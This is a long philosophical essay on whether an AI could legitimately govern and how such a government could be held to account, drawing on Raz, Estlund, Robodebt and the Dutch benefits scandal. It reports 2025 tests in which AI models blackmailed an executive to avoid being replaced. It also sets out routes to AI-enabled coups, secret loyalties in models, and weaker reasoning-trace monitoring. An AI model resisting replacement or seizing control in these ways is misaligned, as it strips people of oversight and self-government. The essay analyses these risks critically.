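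How steeply to tax the rich is a different question, because it depends on fairness as well as arithmetic. But Raz does not reserve moral questions for voters, so his first condition can hold here too if there is a right answer and the AI is more likely than Maria to find it. People who think there is no right answer will say that the AI cannot be better than Maria at finding one.

Now suppose the AI correctly concludes that Maria's country would be slightly better governed if it abolished its monarchy and elected a president. The first condition holds, but the second is doubtful, because many people would rather make this choice themselves and risk getting it slightly wrong, much as they would rather choose their own spouses.

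Raz's condition is hard to apply to a referendum because it concerns a person who decides for herself, and no voter does that. Maria has one vote among millions, and if she is on the losing side, other people decide for her. A defender of the referendum has to add that it is valuable for citizens to decide together, and this claim about collective self-government is not part of Raz's two conditions. That value also has limits. If keeping the king would lead to civil war, it would probably matter more to get the answer right than to have the citizens decide.

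On Raz's account, an AI that made better decisions could have a lot of authority over tax bills, drug safety and building regulations, but perhaps not over the constitution. Raz also holds that people must be able to know who has authority over them, since otherwise they can't use that authority to do better. An accurate map is not much help to a traveller who can't tell it from ten forgeries. Similarly, a perfectly aligned AI could still lack authority because nobody had a good way to establish that it was aligned.

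### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund grants that political questions have right answers and that some people are better than others at finding them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to take his food away.

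Raz could agree about the biscuits, because people should usually decide for themselves what to eat. Estlund's objection is broader. He thinks that power over other people needs a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A view can be qualified without being correct, but not if it is crazy or vicious. The justification fails if anyone with a qualified view could reject it, but it doesn't need unanimous consent or a majority in a poll.

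Estlund argues that rule by the wise fails this requirement even if wise people exist, because qualified people disagree about who is wise. A Catholic and a utilitarian may both believe in moral wisdom but reject each other's lists of who has it.

An AI could reduce this disagreement in some fields. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather, and an AI's record on flood defences might become so good that no qualified person could deny it. Estlund's principle would not then prevent a country from putting the AI in charge of them. Abortion and assisted dying are much harder cases. Bentham's Bulldog would have professional philosophers judge whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but a bishop could reasonably object to philosophers being the judges. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views people don't share, and every such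 view would give some qualified person another reason to doubt the AI's wisdom.

Estlund does care about results. He compares democracy with a jury, whose verdict has authority even when it is mistaken, because a trial, unlike a coin toss, is a reasonable way to find the truth. In his view, democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance and qualified people can accept that it does. They need not accept that it does better than every alternative. Showing that AI decides better would not easily refute his position, because he never claimed that democracy decides best.

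The test's weak point is that its result depends on who counts as "qualified". AI government might pass if denying overwhelming evidence of the AI's wisdom disqualifies a person. But if nearly every thoughtful person counts as qualified, democracy could fail too, since some thoughtful people are anarchists.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that a government has to treat people as equals in a way that they can see, an ideal he calls *public equality*. People disagree about justice and make mistakes, and even honest people tend to be biased towards their own interests and backgrounds. If only some people make the laws for everyone, the others have reason to suspect that their interests count for less. Giving each person an equal say is a public way of treating them all as equals.

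Suppose an AI gives equal weight to everyone in a city and puts the new sewage works in the poorer eastern half because the ground is more suitable there. The residents there have heard this kind of explanation before, so they can't easily tell a fair decision from the old habit of putting unpleasant things near poor people. A vote might not get them a better location, but they would at least know that their judgement had counted as much as anyone's.

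The AI has a better defence than the old city council. It doesn't own a house in the west, and it could publish its calculations. Everyone in the city would also be equal in having no political power over it. Lechterman thinks this may be enough to defeat arguments from social equality. Giving some people more power than others implies that they are wiser or worthier. But an AI would not live among people or receive social privileges, and nobody would doubt that it was cleverer than they were.

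That seems right about the insult of having a king. But public equality also requires that each person's judgement count for something, and excluding everyone does not achieve that. Prison inmates, for example, are one another's equals in this sense even though they don't run the prison.

Another procedural argument is that rule by AI could alienate people from their society. If the laws don't come from their own agency, they may be unable to see their society as something they made, even if the AI always rules in their interests. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters and thinks that many people might accept alienation in exchange for much less injustice. A man imprisoned for a crime he didn't commit probably wouldn't worry much about alienation if an AI judge offered to release him, but he might worry about it under a government that he and his grandchildren could never replace.

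### Does it matter that the ruler is a machine?

The arguments so far would apply to any ruler who made better decisions, not just to an AI. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), John Danaher looks for a problem specific to algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He separates the worry that people don't know what data a system collects about them from the worry that they can't understand how it reaches its decisions. He concentrates on the second, opacity. He argues that better results are not enough to make a decision legitimate if the people bound by it can't follow the reasoning behind it, because then they can't take part in making the decision or judge whether it is acceptable. He sees no readily available solution.

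An AI could explain its decisions, probably more clearly than most ministers do, but an explanation can be clear and persuasive without describing what produced the decision. Researchers can currently check for this, in part, by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has said that this method may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Better decisions might therefore come with less insight into how the AI makes them.

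But democracies tolerate a lot of opacity. Voters mark their ballots in secret and never have to justify them. English juries deliberate in private and don't give reasons for their verdicts. If elections and jury trials are legitimate, opacity alone can't make a decision illegitimate.

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to a violation of people's rights or of obligations towards them. A minister who hides the reason for cancelling a pension does wrong because she owes the pensioner an explanation. Algorithmic systems do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards philosophers use for human governments apply less strongly to these systems, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs new arguments.

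The first step is convincing, because it explains why a secret ballot is acceptable and a secret pension decision isn't. The second is less convincing, because if the ministry replaces an official with a system that owes the pensioner nothing, the ministry still owes her an explanation. If no human authority remains behind the system, then perhaps nobody owes her one, but this looks more like an argument against AI government than a defence of it.

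Henrik Skaug Sætra considered a wider set of objections in "A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence" (2020). The five he examined were:

- People are political by nature and would lose something if they no longer governed themselves.
- A government is legitimate only if its people take part in it.
- Machines have no morality.
- Government should be transparent.
- Government should be accountable.

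Sætra concludes that none of these objections defeats the case for an AI technocracy, as long as there are mechanisms for control and backup, and as long as people keep control over society's direction and fundamental goals. He thinks such a system might even improve participation and legitimacy.

Sætra's answers depend mostly on his conditions. If people choose the goals, they still have some politics to take part in, and the machine's morality can come from them. They can also judge the machine partly by whether it meets the goals, even if they don't understand every calculation, and the backup gives them something to do if it fails. Without human control over the goals, the first three objections are nearly as strong as before. Sætra is therefore defending something closer to very extensive delegated administration than to rule by Lechterman's algocrat. His answers don't help defend rule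 by an AI that decides for itself what a good society is.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram go further and argue in "Rule by Automation" (2022) that machines have an advantage over human officials. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality by how people relate to one another. On these theories, a person is free if nobody can interfere with her at will, and equal if nobody stands above her. Someone who needs a caseworker's approval to get housing benefit has to stay on his good side, which is a form of subordination even if he treats her well. If an automated system applies the rules, she doesn't have to please anyone. Sparks and Jayaram see this as a fuller version of the rule of law. They also mention another reading of these theories, on which people need valuable relationships with those in power, which might be a reason to keep some human discretion.

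This is a good argument for automating housing benefit, if the rules are decent and the system applies them correctly. It is a weaker argument for letting an AI govern a country, because such an AI would have enormous discretion. People can be subordinate to a king but not to the weather, however much damage it does, because a king makes decisions and the weather doesn't. An AI that has aims, weighs reasons and can change its mind seems closer to a king, though it might govern much better.

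A claimant who no longer depends on a caseworker may still depend on the people who can change the AI, such as the minister who sets its rules or the company that trains it. Freeing citizens from these people as well would require an AI that no one could redirect, including voters.

### The quarrel of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand power to AI at all. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a summit held by the news organisation Semafor that it is "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if it means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. According to a Vietnamese account of the event, Soha's *Cha đẻ ChatGPT vừa giải thích tại sao mọi người lại ghét*,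 he would turn down the deal himself.

This remark is more about public acceptance than legitimacy, since a sales pitch can fail even when the product is good. Altman was blunter on 18 November, when he told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

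Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In the same post he called for technology that gives everyone more agency, but he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of an alternative and did not say that Meta would slow down. Fithian himself wanted to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international deal with China. In another post, Wang did say that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies, including Meta, to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead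 of on AI that improves itself.

Neither Altman nor Wang named Anthropic, but *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a 25 November Axios report by Mills (2026), connected their remarks to views inside the company. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees agree that people will eventually give superintelligent systems authority over them, and that this will often be the right choice if it can be done safely. In the instrumentalist reasoning she describes, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, just as continuing to drive might become irrational once self-driving cars are safer.

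The sources are anonymous, and "some employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the company. The report's headline also referred to surrendering free will, which goes much further than handing over some decisions. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

People who expect AI rule don't necessarily want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that this expectation was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who held it thought AI rule was good. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views and not the company's, describes how competition could lead to AI rule. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop managing. If this happens across the economy,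 people lose control of commerce and increasingly of politics, without anyone claiming that the AIs have a right to rule.

Amodei replied on the same day as the Axios report, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea. His main argument is about autocracy. Its advocates, he wrote, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better, faster or more decisive decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

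Many of the usual arguments against autocrats, such as that they steal, surround themselves with flatterers and start wars to stay popular, would not apply to an aligned AI. Sparks and Jayaram would add that living under a machine is not the same as living under another person. But Amodei grants for the sake of argument that the autocrat decides better. He relies instead on self-determination, which people lose whether the ruler is a benevolent general or a benevolent computer. The post asserts that self-determination matters more than better decisions but doesn't really argue for it, and someone who shares Alexander's view of the state could still reject that claim.

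It seems safer to conclude that better decisions can give an AI authority over particular matters, but not a general right to rule. The case is strongest for technical matters on which people have little reason to decide for themselves and can check how well the AI does. For a general right to rule, people would at least have to authorise the AI through a procedure that treats them as equals and that they could use again to change their minds. An elected AI president might meet this standard, but an AI that gradually took over because it was good at its job would not, even if it governed better. Teslo similarly complains that in the handover scenarios she hears in San Francisco, it is difficult to see what part the consent of most of humanity plays.

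The Axios report by Mills also listed earlier remarks in which Amodei seemed to favour giving AI more control. He told the New York Times in February 2026 that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to people. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.

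Most of these fit the distinction he draws between governing and doing specific tasks, such as running a laboratory. In his post, he pointed out that Anthropic had refused to let anyone use its existing models for autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. According to Mills, he has also said there will be "many cases where we do want to stay ...", even if people make worse decisions. This is what one would expect from someone who thinks self-determination matters apart from results.

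The remark about resources is harder to explain away. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, so an AI that did it for a whole economy would in effect be governing. The essay presents this only as one possibility, so it doesn't prove that he favours AI rule. But the post doesn't discuss the remark, and anyone who wants to let AI do tasks but not govern will have to say whether allocating an economy's resources is a task or a form of government.

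Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. He has a point, but he also had commercial reasons to answer quickly, because Anthropic had gone public the week before. Rejecting rule by AI doesn't settle which people should rule. Altman raised this problem himself in a podcast interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. Besides the loss of control to AI, he feared that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else".

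### Public acceptance

Politicians and executives often speak as if hardly anyone would accept rule by AI, but in 2021 a lot of people liked the idea of replacing some politicians. Researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed people in Europe, China, the United States and elsewhere. Lechterman gives these figures for support:

| Respondents | Support for replacing at least some politicians with AI |
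|---|---|
| China | More than 75% |
| Europe | 51% |
| United States | 40% |
| Britain | 31% |

CNBC reported at the time that the researchers asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Human members would still debate and vote, and could outvote the AI if they kept most of the seats, so a respondent could support the proposal without wanting an AI to run the country. Respondents might also have been thinking mainly about how much they disliked their current representatives. ChatGPT did not yet exist in 2021, so few respondents had ever had a long conversation with an AI.

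Americans had become less friendly towards AI by late 2026. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, mentions recent polls that found substantial concern about AI and data centres. Soha reports that American voters in many places had approved limits or bans on new AI data centres, with about 40 local measures in force. But these votes were partly about electricity bills, water and noise, so a person who opposed a data centre nearby might still want an AI judge.

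Even a clear majority for AI government in an opinion poll would not make it legitimate, just as leading in the polls does not entitle a candidate to take office. People who tell a pollster that they would like an AI to rule have not authorised it to rule everyone else. A poll could still show whether voters would be likely to approve a lawful handover, but researchers would need to ask about an AI that makes the final decisions, with separate questions about one that voters could remove and one that they couldn't.

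## How could an AI government be held to account?

A country might elect an AI fairly and find two years later that it had wrongly cut disability payments to thousands of people. Someone would then have to establish what had happened, decide whether it was acceptable and do something about it, and the fairness of the election wouldn't help with any of those tasks.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, divides accountability into three steps: explanation, questioning, and a judgement that may have consequences. Bovens calls whoever hears the explanation a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. He argues that publishing information isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it, and neither is consultation, because it happens before a decision rather than after. A citizens' assembly that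 tells an AI what people want from their hospitals is therefore only being consulted. To help hold the AI to account, it would have to question a decision the AI had already made, such as closing a hospital.

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to William I, who in 1085 made the property holders of England list what they owned. Rulers held their subjects to account, and subjects came to expect the same of rulers only much later. An AI government could bring back the older arrangement without anyone intending it, because it would probably have exact records of every citizen's income, while few citizens could explain how it set their taxes.

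### Explaining and questioning

An AI could write every claimant a separate explanation, which no ministry has the staff to do. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends short, plain letters that give reasons for decisions with serious consequences. Where individual explanations aren't feasible, he wants the government to publish a stable statement of what the system tries to do and what it will not do. He also wants people to be able to appeal to an impartial reviewer, with published deadlines and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. If the ministry corrects only the payment of the claimant who appealed, it will repeat the mistake for others in her position.

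Questioning an AI has one advantage over questioning a minister. A committee could give the AI the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's surname, and count the refusals. But a minister works among other people, who remember things and keep emails. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints her overview. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, she quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce. A committee investigating an AI government might have nobody to ask except the AI and copies of it.

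Oversight can also be too slow. Engin and colleagues point out that a parliament that examines an automated system once a session is reviewing a historical record. They also worry about patterns that no single complaint would reveal. For example, a system could treat one group slightly worse in each of a million decisions, none of them bad enough to appeal. They therefore want institutions that continuously monitor the overall pattern of decisions and have the power to correct it.

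AI auditors could do much of this monitoring. But Engin and colleagues argue that when one AI system reviews another, the chain of authorisation gets longer without ending in a person who is responsible. Their argument seems hasty if it rules out AI auditors with real power. Bovens's definition doesn't require the forum to be human, and an auditor that could stop the governing AI would hold it to account better than a human committee that couldn't. People would still want to know who could stop the auditor, because if no group of people could, citizens would be trusting the last AI in the chain just as they would otherwise have trusted the first.

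### Punishing, retraining and removing an AI

Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely providing information. The consequences don't have to follow in every case, and they don't have to be penalties. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get people redress. His examples of consequences include fines, resignations, bad publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend a decision.

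Penalties work on ministers because ministers want to keep their jobs, their savings and their good names. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career was ruined by publicity about allegations of nepotism. It's hard to think of an equivalent penalty for an AI. A fine would come out of the treasury, so the people the AI had wronged would help pay it. Prison would have little effect on a system that can run as thousands of copies.

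Threatening an AI is pointless if it doesn't care what happens to it, and if it does care, the threat could give it a reason to hide its mistakes or make itself difficult to remove. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies worked as email agents in fictional firms and sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The scenarios were contrived and the models are now old, but the tests illustrate why people might prefer a ruler that is indifferent to its own removal. Consequences would not deter such an AI, so they would have to repair the damage and prevent more.

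An AI government could be sanctioned without being dismissed. A court could order the state to compensate people, or block a decision before it took effect. It could also stop the AI from running disability payments but leave it in charge of the railways. Engineers could restore an earlier version of the AI. These measures are modest and mostly reversible, so a body overseeing the AI would probably use them more readily than dismissal.

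Retraining has no real human counterpart. A ministry may spend years trying to correct a prejudice among ten thousand caseworkers, but engineers could in principle correct an AI in every office overnight. Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a committee that ordered retraining because of errors in disability payments would need someone to check pensions as well. Whoever did the retraining, which might be a private company, would also gain a lot of power, because they could change the AI's views while it remained in government.

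Removal is a credible threat only if people can manage without the system. American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, and its collapse left four big firms to audit most large companies. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes. Prosecutors settled for a large payment and outside supervision, and many observers thought they were reluctant to leave only three firms. An AI that ran the hospitals and the power grid would be much harder to replace than an accounting firm. Another company's AI might take over, or people might, if they had kept the necessary skills. Replacing it with the same company's next model might be little more than an upgrade.

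### Who takes the blame?

Punishing a person may be the alternative if punishing the AI makes no sense, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that this would often be unfair. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have predicted and controlled its behavior. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could predict. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

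In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before, and a state could similarly pay for its AI's mistakes without finding anyone at fault. That would compensate the victims, but they may also want someone to blame. They could blame the officials who put the AI in charge knowing it was unpredictable, but the case for this would weaken over time. Thirty years after the handoff, most of those officials might be dead, and earlier AIs might have designed the one that made the mistake.

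Institutions under pressure are more likely to blame the wrong person than to blame nobody. Engin and colleagues describe how responsibility for an automated decision gets lost among those who designed, bought, deployed and oversaw the system, because they all point to one another. The easiest person to blame is then whoever was closest to the controls. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame and the system is protected.

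One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The light the operators relied on showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. Many early accounts still blamed the operators for not noticing that it was open.

An AI government could create thousands of jobs in which people take the blame for decisions they can't properly check or stop, if it employed them only to reassure the public. An official might have to approve 300 deportations a day, and she would be named as the approver if one of them sent a man to his death. Jurors who signed an AI's verdict would be in the same position. Citizens chosen by lot for an oversight panel would be too, if the panel met for a day and had no power to stop anything, because the government could later say that ordinary people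 had approved the policy. Blaming these people would make the AI look supervised without fixing the system.

Fairly simple rules could reduce the danger that a human reviewer is blamed for the system's mistakes. She could have the right to decline to sign, which would stop the decision until someone had examined it properly. The file could record what the system showed her and how long she had to review it, and an inquiry could begin with whoever set her quota. Witnesses, complainants and journalists are less likely to be blamed, since nobody can claim that they approved anything.

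### Robodebt

Two scandals show how badly accountability can fail when a government automates even a small part of its work. In both, people designed the scheme, elected ministers were in charge of it, and courts could overrule the ministers, so neither was government by AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had understated their income by comparing what they had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a whole year. But benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would treat her as earning A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and could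 turn her honest claim into a debt.

Officials had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, but from September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

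Many people could have stopped the scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation and agreed that officials should work on it. The proposal that went to the cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then.

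The Commonwealth Ombudsman did investigate. Social services officials gave him a new legal opinion that cited no statute or case, and in April 2017 he reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers quoted his report to critics for the next two years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging did not prove them, but nobody published their decisions. The department corrected each of those cases and kept using averaging in others. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked them to finish it.

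Two welfare recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, forced a change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping this would end her case, but it also had to ask the Solicitor-General for advice. He confirmed in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, about five years after the first legal warning and three years after the full launch. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

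Consequences for the officials came even more slowly. Holmes referred some of them to other bodies in a sealed chapter of her 2023 report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six of them, partly because it could not impose a sanction itself, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It later investigated them and heard 39 witnesses in private, which a critic attacks in Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

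Robodebt was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the central calculation was a division and the people in charge had legal advice about what was wrong with it. Forums for holding them to account also existed, but the Ombudsman accepted a poor explanation, and the tribunal could correct only the cases in front of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government give people a clear way to seek review, let independent experts examine its algorithms and consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. These are sensible changes, though the last would add another oversight body to a system in which four had already failed.

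### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and ordered parents to repay tens of thousands of euros. Its software treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into state care, though that figure includes any who would have gone into care anyway. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, cite the case in a 2026 article against the Emirates' plan for services delivered by AI agents.

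Ramos and Stojmenova Duh attribute the accusations to a self-learning system and date them to 2021. The government resigned that year, but most of the accusations were much older. The software also did less than they suggest. It selected applications for officials to check, while other families came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations. Officials then applied the law so harshly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her small share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit.

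Again, plenty of people could have intervened. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014, and recommended compensation. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, had warned her superiors that the authority was wrong, but they didn't act on her advice. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

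The lawyer Eva González Pérez kept bringing parents' complaints, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept drawing attention to the affair. The court changed its position five years after the authority had stopped the 232 families' benefits. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election in March and he remained prime minister.

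In both countries, results came from the people the system had hurt and from the lawyers and reporters who took them seriously. This suggests that pressing complaints would still be a useful civic role under an AI government, provided that complainants could reach a forum with power over the AI. The role is also unpleasant, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh point out that automated systems tend to make citizens prove their innocence, which is hardest for people with little time or money. Officials from several countries wrote in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* in September 2026 that the technology is already developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

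### Why rulers obey courts

The Federal Court could end Robodebt only because ministers, programmers and debt collectors did what the law required. They could have ignored the court, but when a government openly defies its courts, its own staff may stop obeying it.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most of the army would not defend the elected government. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. Soldiers can refuse too. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament managed to vote against it within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

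Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that democracies survive largely because would-be tyrants need workers and soldiers, who mostly believe in democracy. AI could replace both. He adds that a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology might make his rule permanent, so a single defeat for the defenders of freedom could be final. He doesn't think giving everyone an equal share of the economy's AI systems would be enough, because whoever commanded the armed ones could take the rest.

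Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way to lose this leverage in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). States look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, a government can get its revenue from AI companies and has less to lose by neglecting people, as some oil-rich governments do. The economy, the state and culture also influence one another, so when people lose influence over one, it becomes harder to keep their influence over the others. Companies with few employees might lobby for laws that suit their AI systems, and voters who get their news from the same systems might not object. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each decision could look sensible to the person making it.

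A government can be responsive to people it doesn't need, at least if it has good institutions. Many democracies treat retired people generously, mainly because they vote, even though they don't work or fight. Norway treats its citizens well even though its oil revenue makes it less dependent on them. But retired people's votes count only because officials carry out election results and soldiers don't prevent them. If AIs replaced those officials and soldiers, everyone would be in the same position as retired people, and nobody would have much leverage if the AIs stopped respecting election results.

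"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, describes a faster route. Coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, but the paper argues that AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state could replace reluctant generals and officials with AIs loyal to him personally. An executive at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and the model might pass it on to the successors it helps to build. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

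The paper focuses mainly on the risk of human usurpers. An AI that already governed could usurp power even more easily, because it could do the civil service's work itself. A general strike would put little pressure on it if people no longer did the work.

### Refusing and holding keys

Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and preventing any small group from having sole control of the most capable ones. In some respects an AI soldier could be better at refusing than a person, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

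But human soldiers each decide whether to obey, so a general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd can't be sure how many will do it. That uncertainty deters some generals from trying. Copies of one AI would probably all refuse or all fire, and someone who found the right flaw, or had access to the training, could turn the whole army at once. Alexander compares relying on AI soldiers who are loyal to democracy with relying on human soldiers, as democracies do now, and calls the new arrangement "just more final". A human army's opinions also change as younger generations join, while an army of AIs would keep the opinions it got in training until someone changed them. An order that seemed right to the governing AI would probably also seem right to its soldiers if they had the same training.

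Dividing authority could help with that. The police, the army and the payment system might use AIs from different companies, each under a different institution, so that a coup would require several to fail together. Alexander's objection to dividing control among officials is that they could conspire, and this applies to AIs too. Robodebt suggests that separate institutions can also fail without conspiring. Australia's ombudsman, tribunal, information commissioner and office for coordinating government legal work were all separate from the department, but they were ineffective.

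Voters themselves could also hold the digital keys to the armed AIs, though Alexander doubts that anyone will build such a system. A missile can arrive in half an hour, which leaves little time to collect signatures. Voters also can't assess a secret operation, and most would probably follow the recommendation in a summary. Employers could demand to watch their staff sign. The system would also need signatures from 51% of eligible voters, which is nearly 80% of the number who voted in the 2024 US presidential election, when turnout was about 64%.

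The high threshold helps to stop a coup, because people who ignored the request would in effect be refusing it. But it would work poorly in a war, so voters might let the army defend the borders under standing rules and keep their keys for a few kinds of order, such as using armed AIs against people at home. The lock would have to be physical or at least very hard to bypass, and people would need some assurance about who had designed it, because a governing AI that had designed the lock might also be able to open it without the voters' keys.

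Several hundred citizens, chosen by lottery for a fixed term, might be better than the whole electorate at deciding whether to approve an order to deploy armed machines. They could spend a day questioning the people or AIs requesting the order, which would not take effect without their agreement. They would be easier to threaten than millions of voters, so their names might have to stay secret until their term ended. They would also see less than a soldier, who can look at the crowd he is supposed to shoot, but they could refuse without risking a court martial, and their refusal would stop the deployment. Most would finish their term without receiving a request, and they would still have been useful if nobody made one because everyone expected them to refuse.

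## What would people owe under an AI government, and could service be required of them?

If a country used a lottery to choose several hundred citizens to approve or refuse the use of its armed machines, many of those chosen would rather stay at home. One of them might say that she never agreed to live under an AI, that it obviously doesn't need her help, and that she owes it nothing. If she is right, it is hard to see how the state could justify fining her for staying away.

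A political obligation is a duty to obey the law because it is the law. People don't need one to see that murder is wrong, but it matters where, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out, the law forbids or requires things that would otherwise be up to the individual, such as filing a tax return by 31 January. Philosophers disagree about where the duty comes from, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), and sceptics such as A. John Simmons think most people have no general duty to obey even a fairly just state. If the sceptics are right, most people have no such duty for an AI government to remove. But many philosophers still defend the duty, mostly by appealing to consent, fair play, justice or membership, and government by AI affects these arguments in different ways.

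### Consent

John Locke derived the duty to obey from the consent of the governed, and thought people could consent tacitly just by being in a country's territory. David Hume replied that, by this reasoning, a man carried onto a ship asleep would consent to obey the captain by not jumping into the sea. Simmons accepts that consent can create obligations, but thinks very few people have given the right kind, because most have never had to say yes or no.

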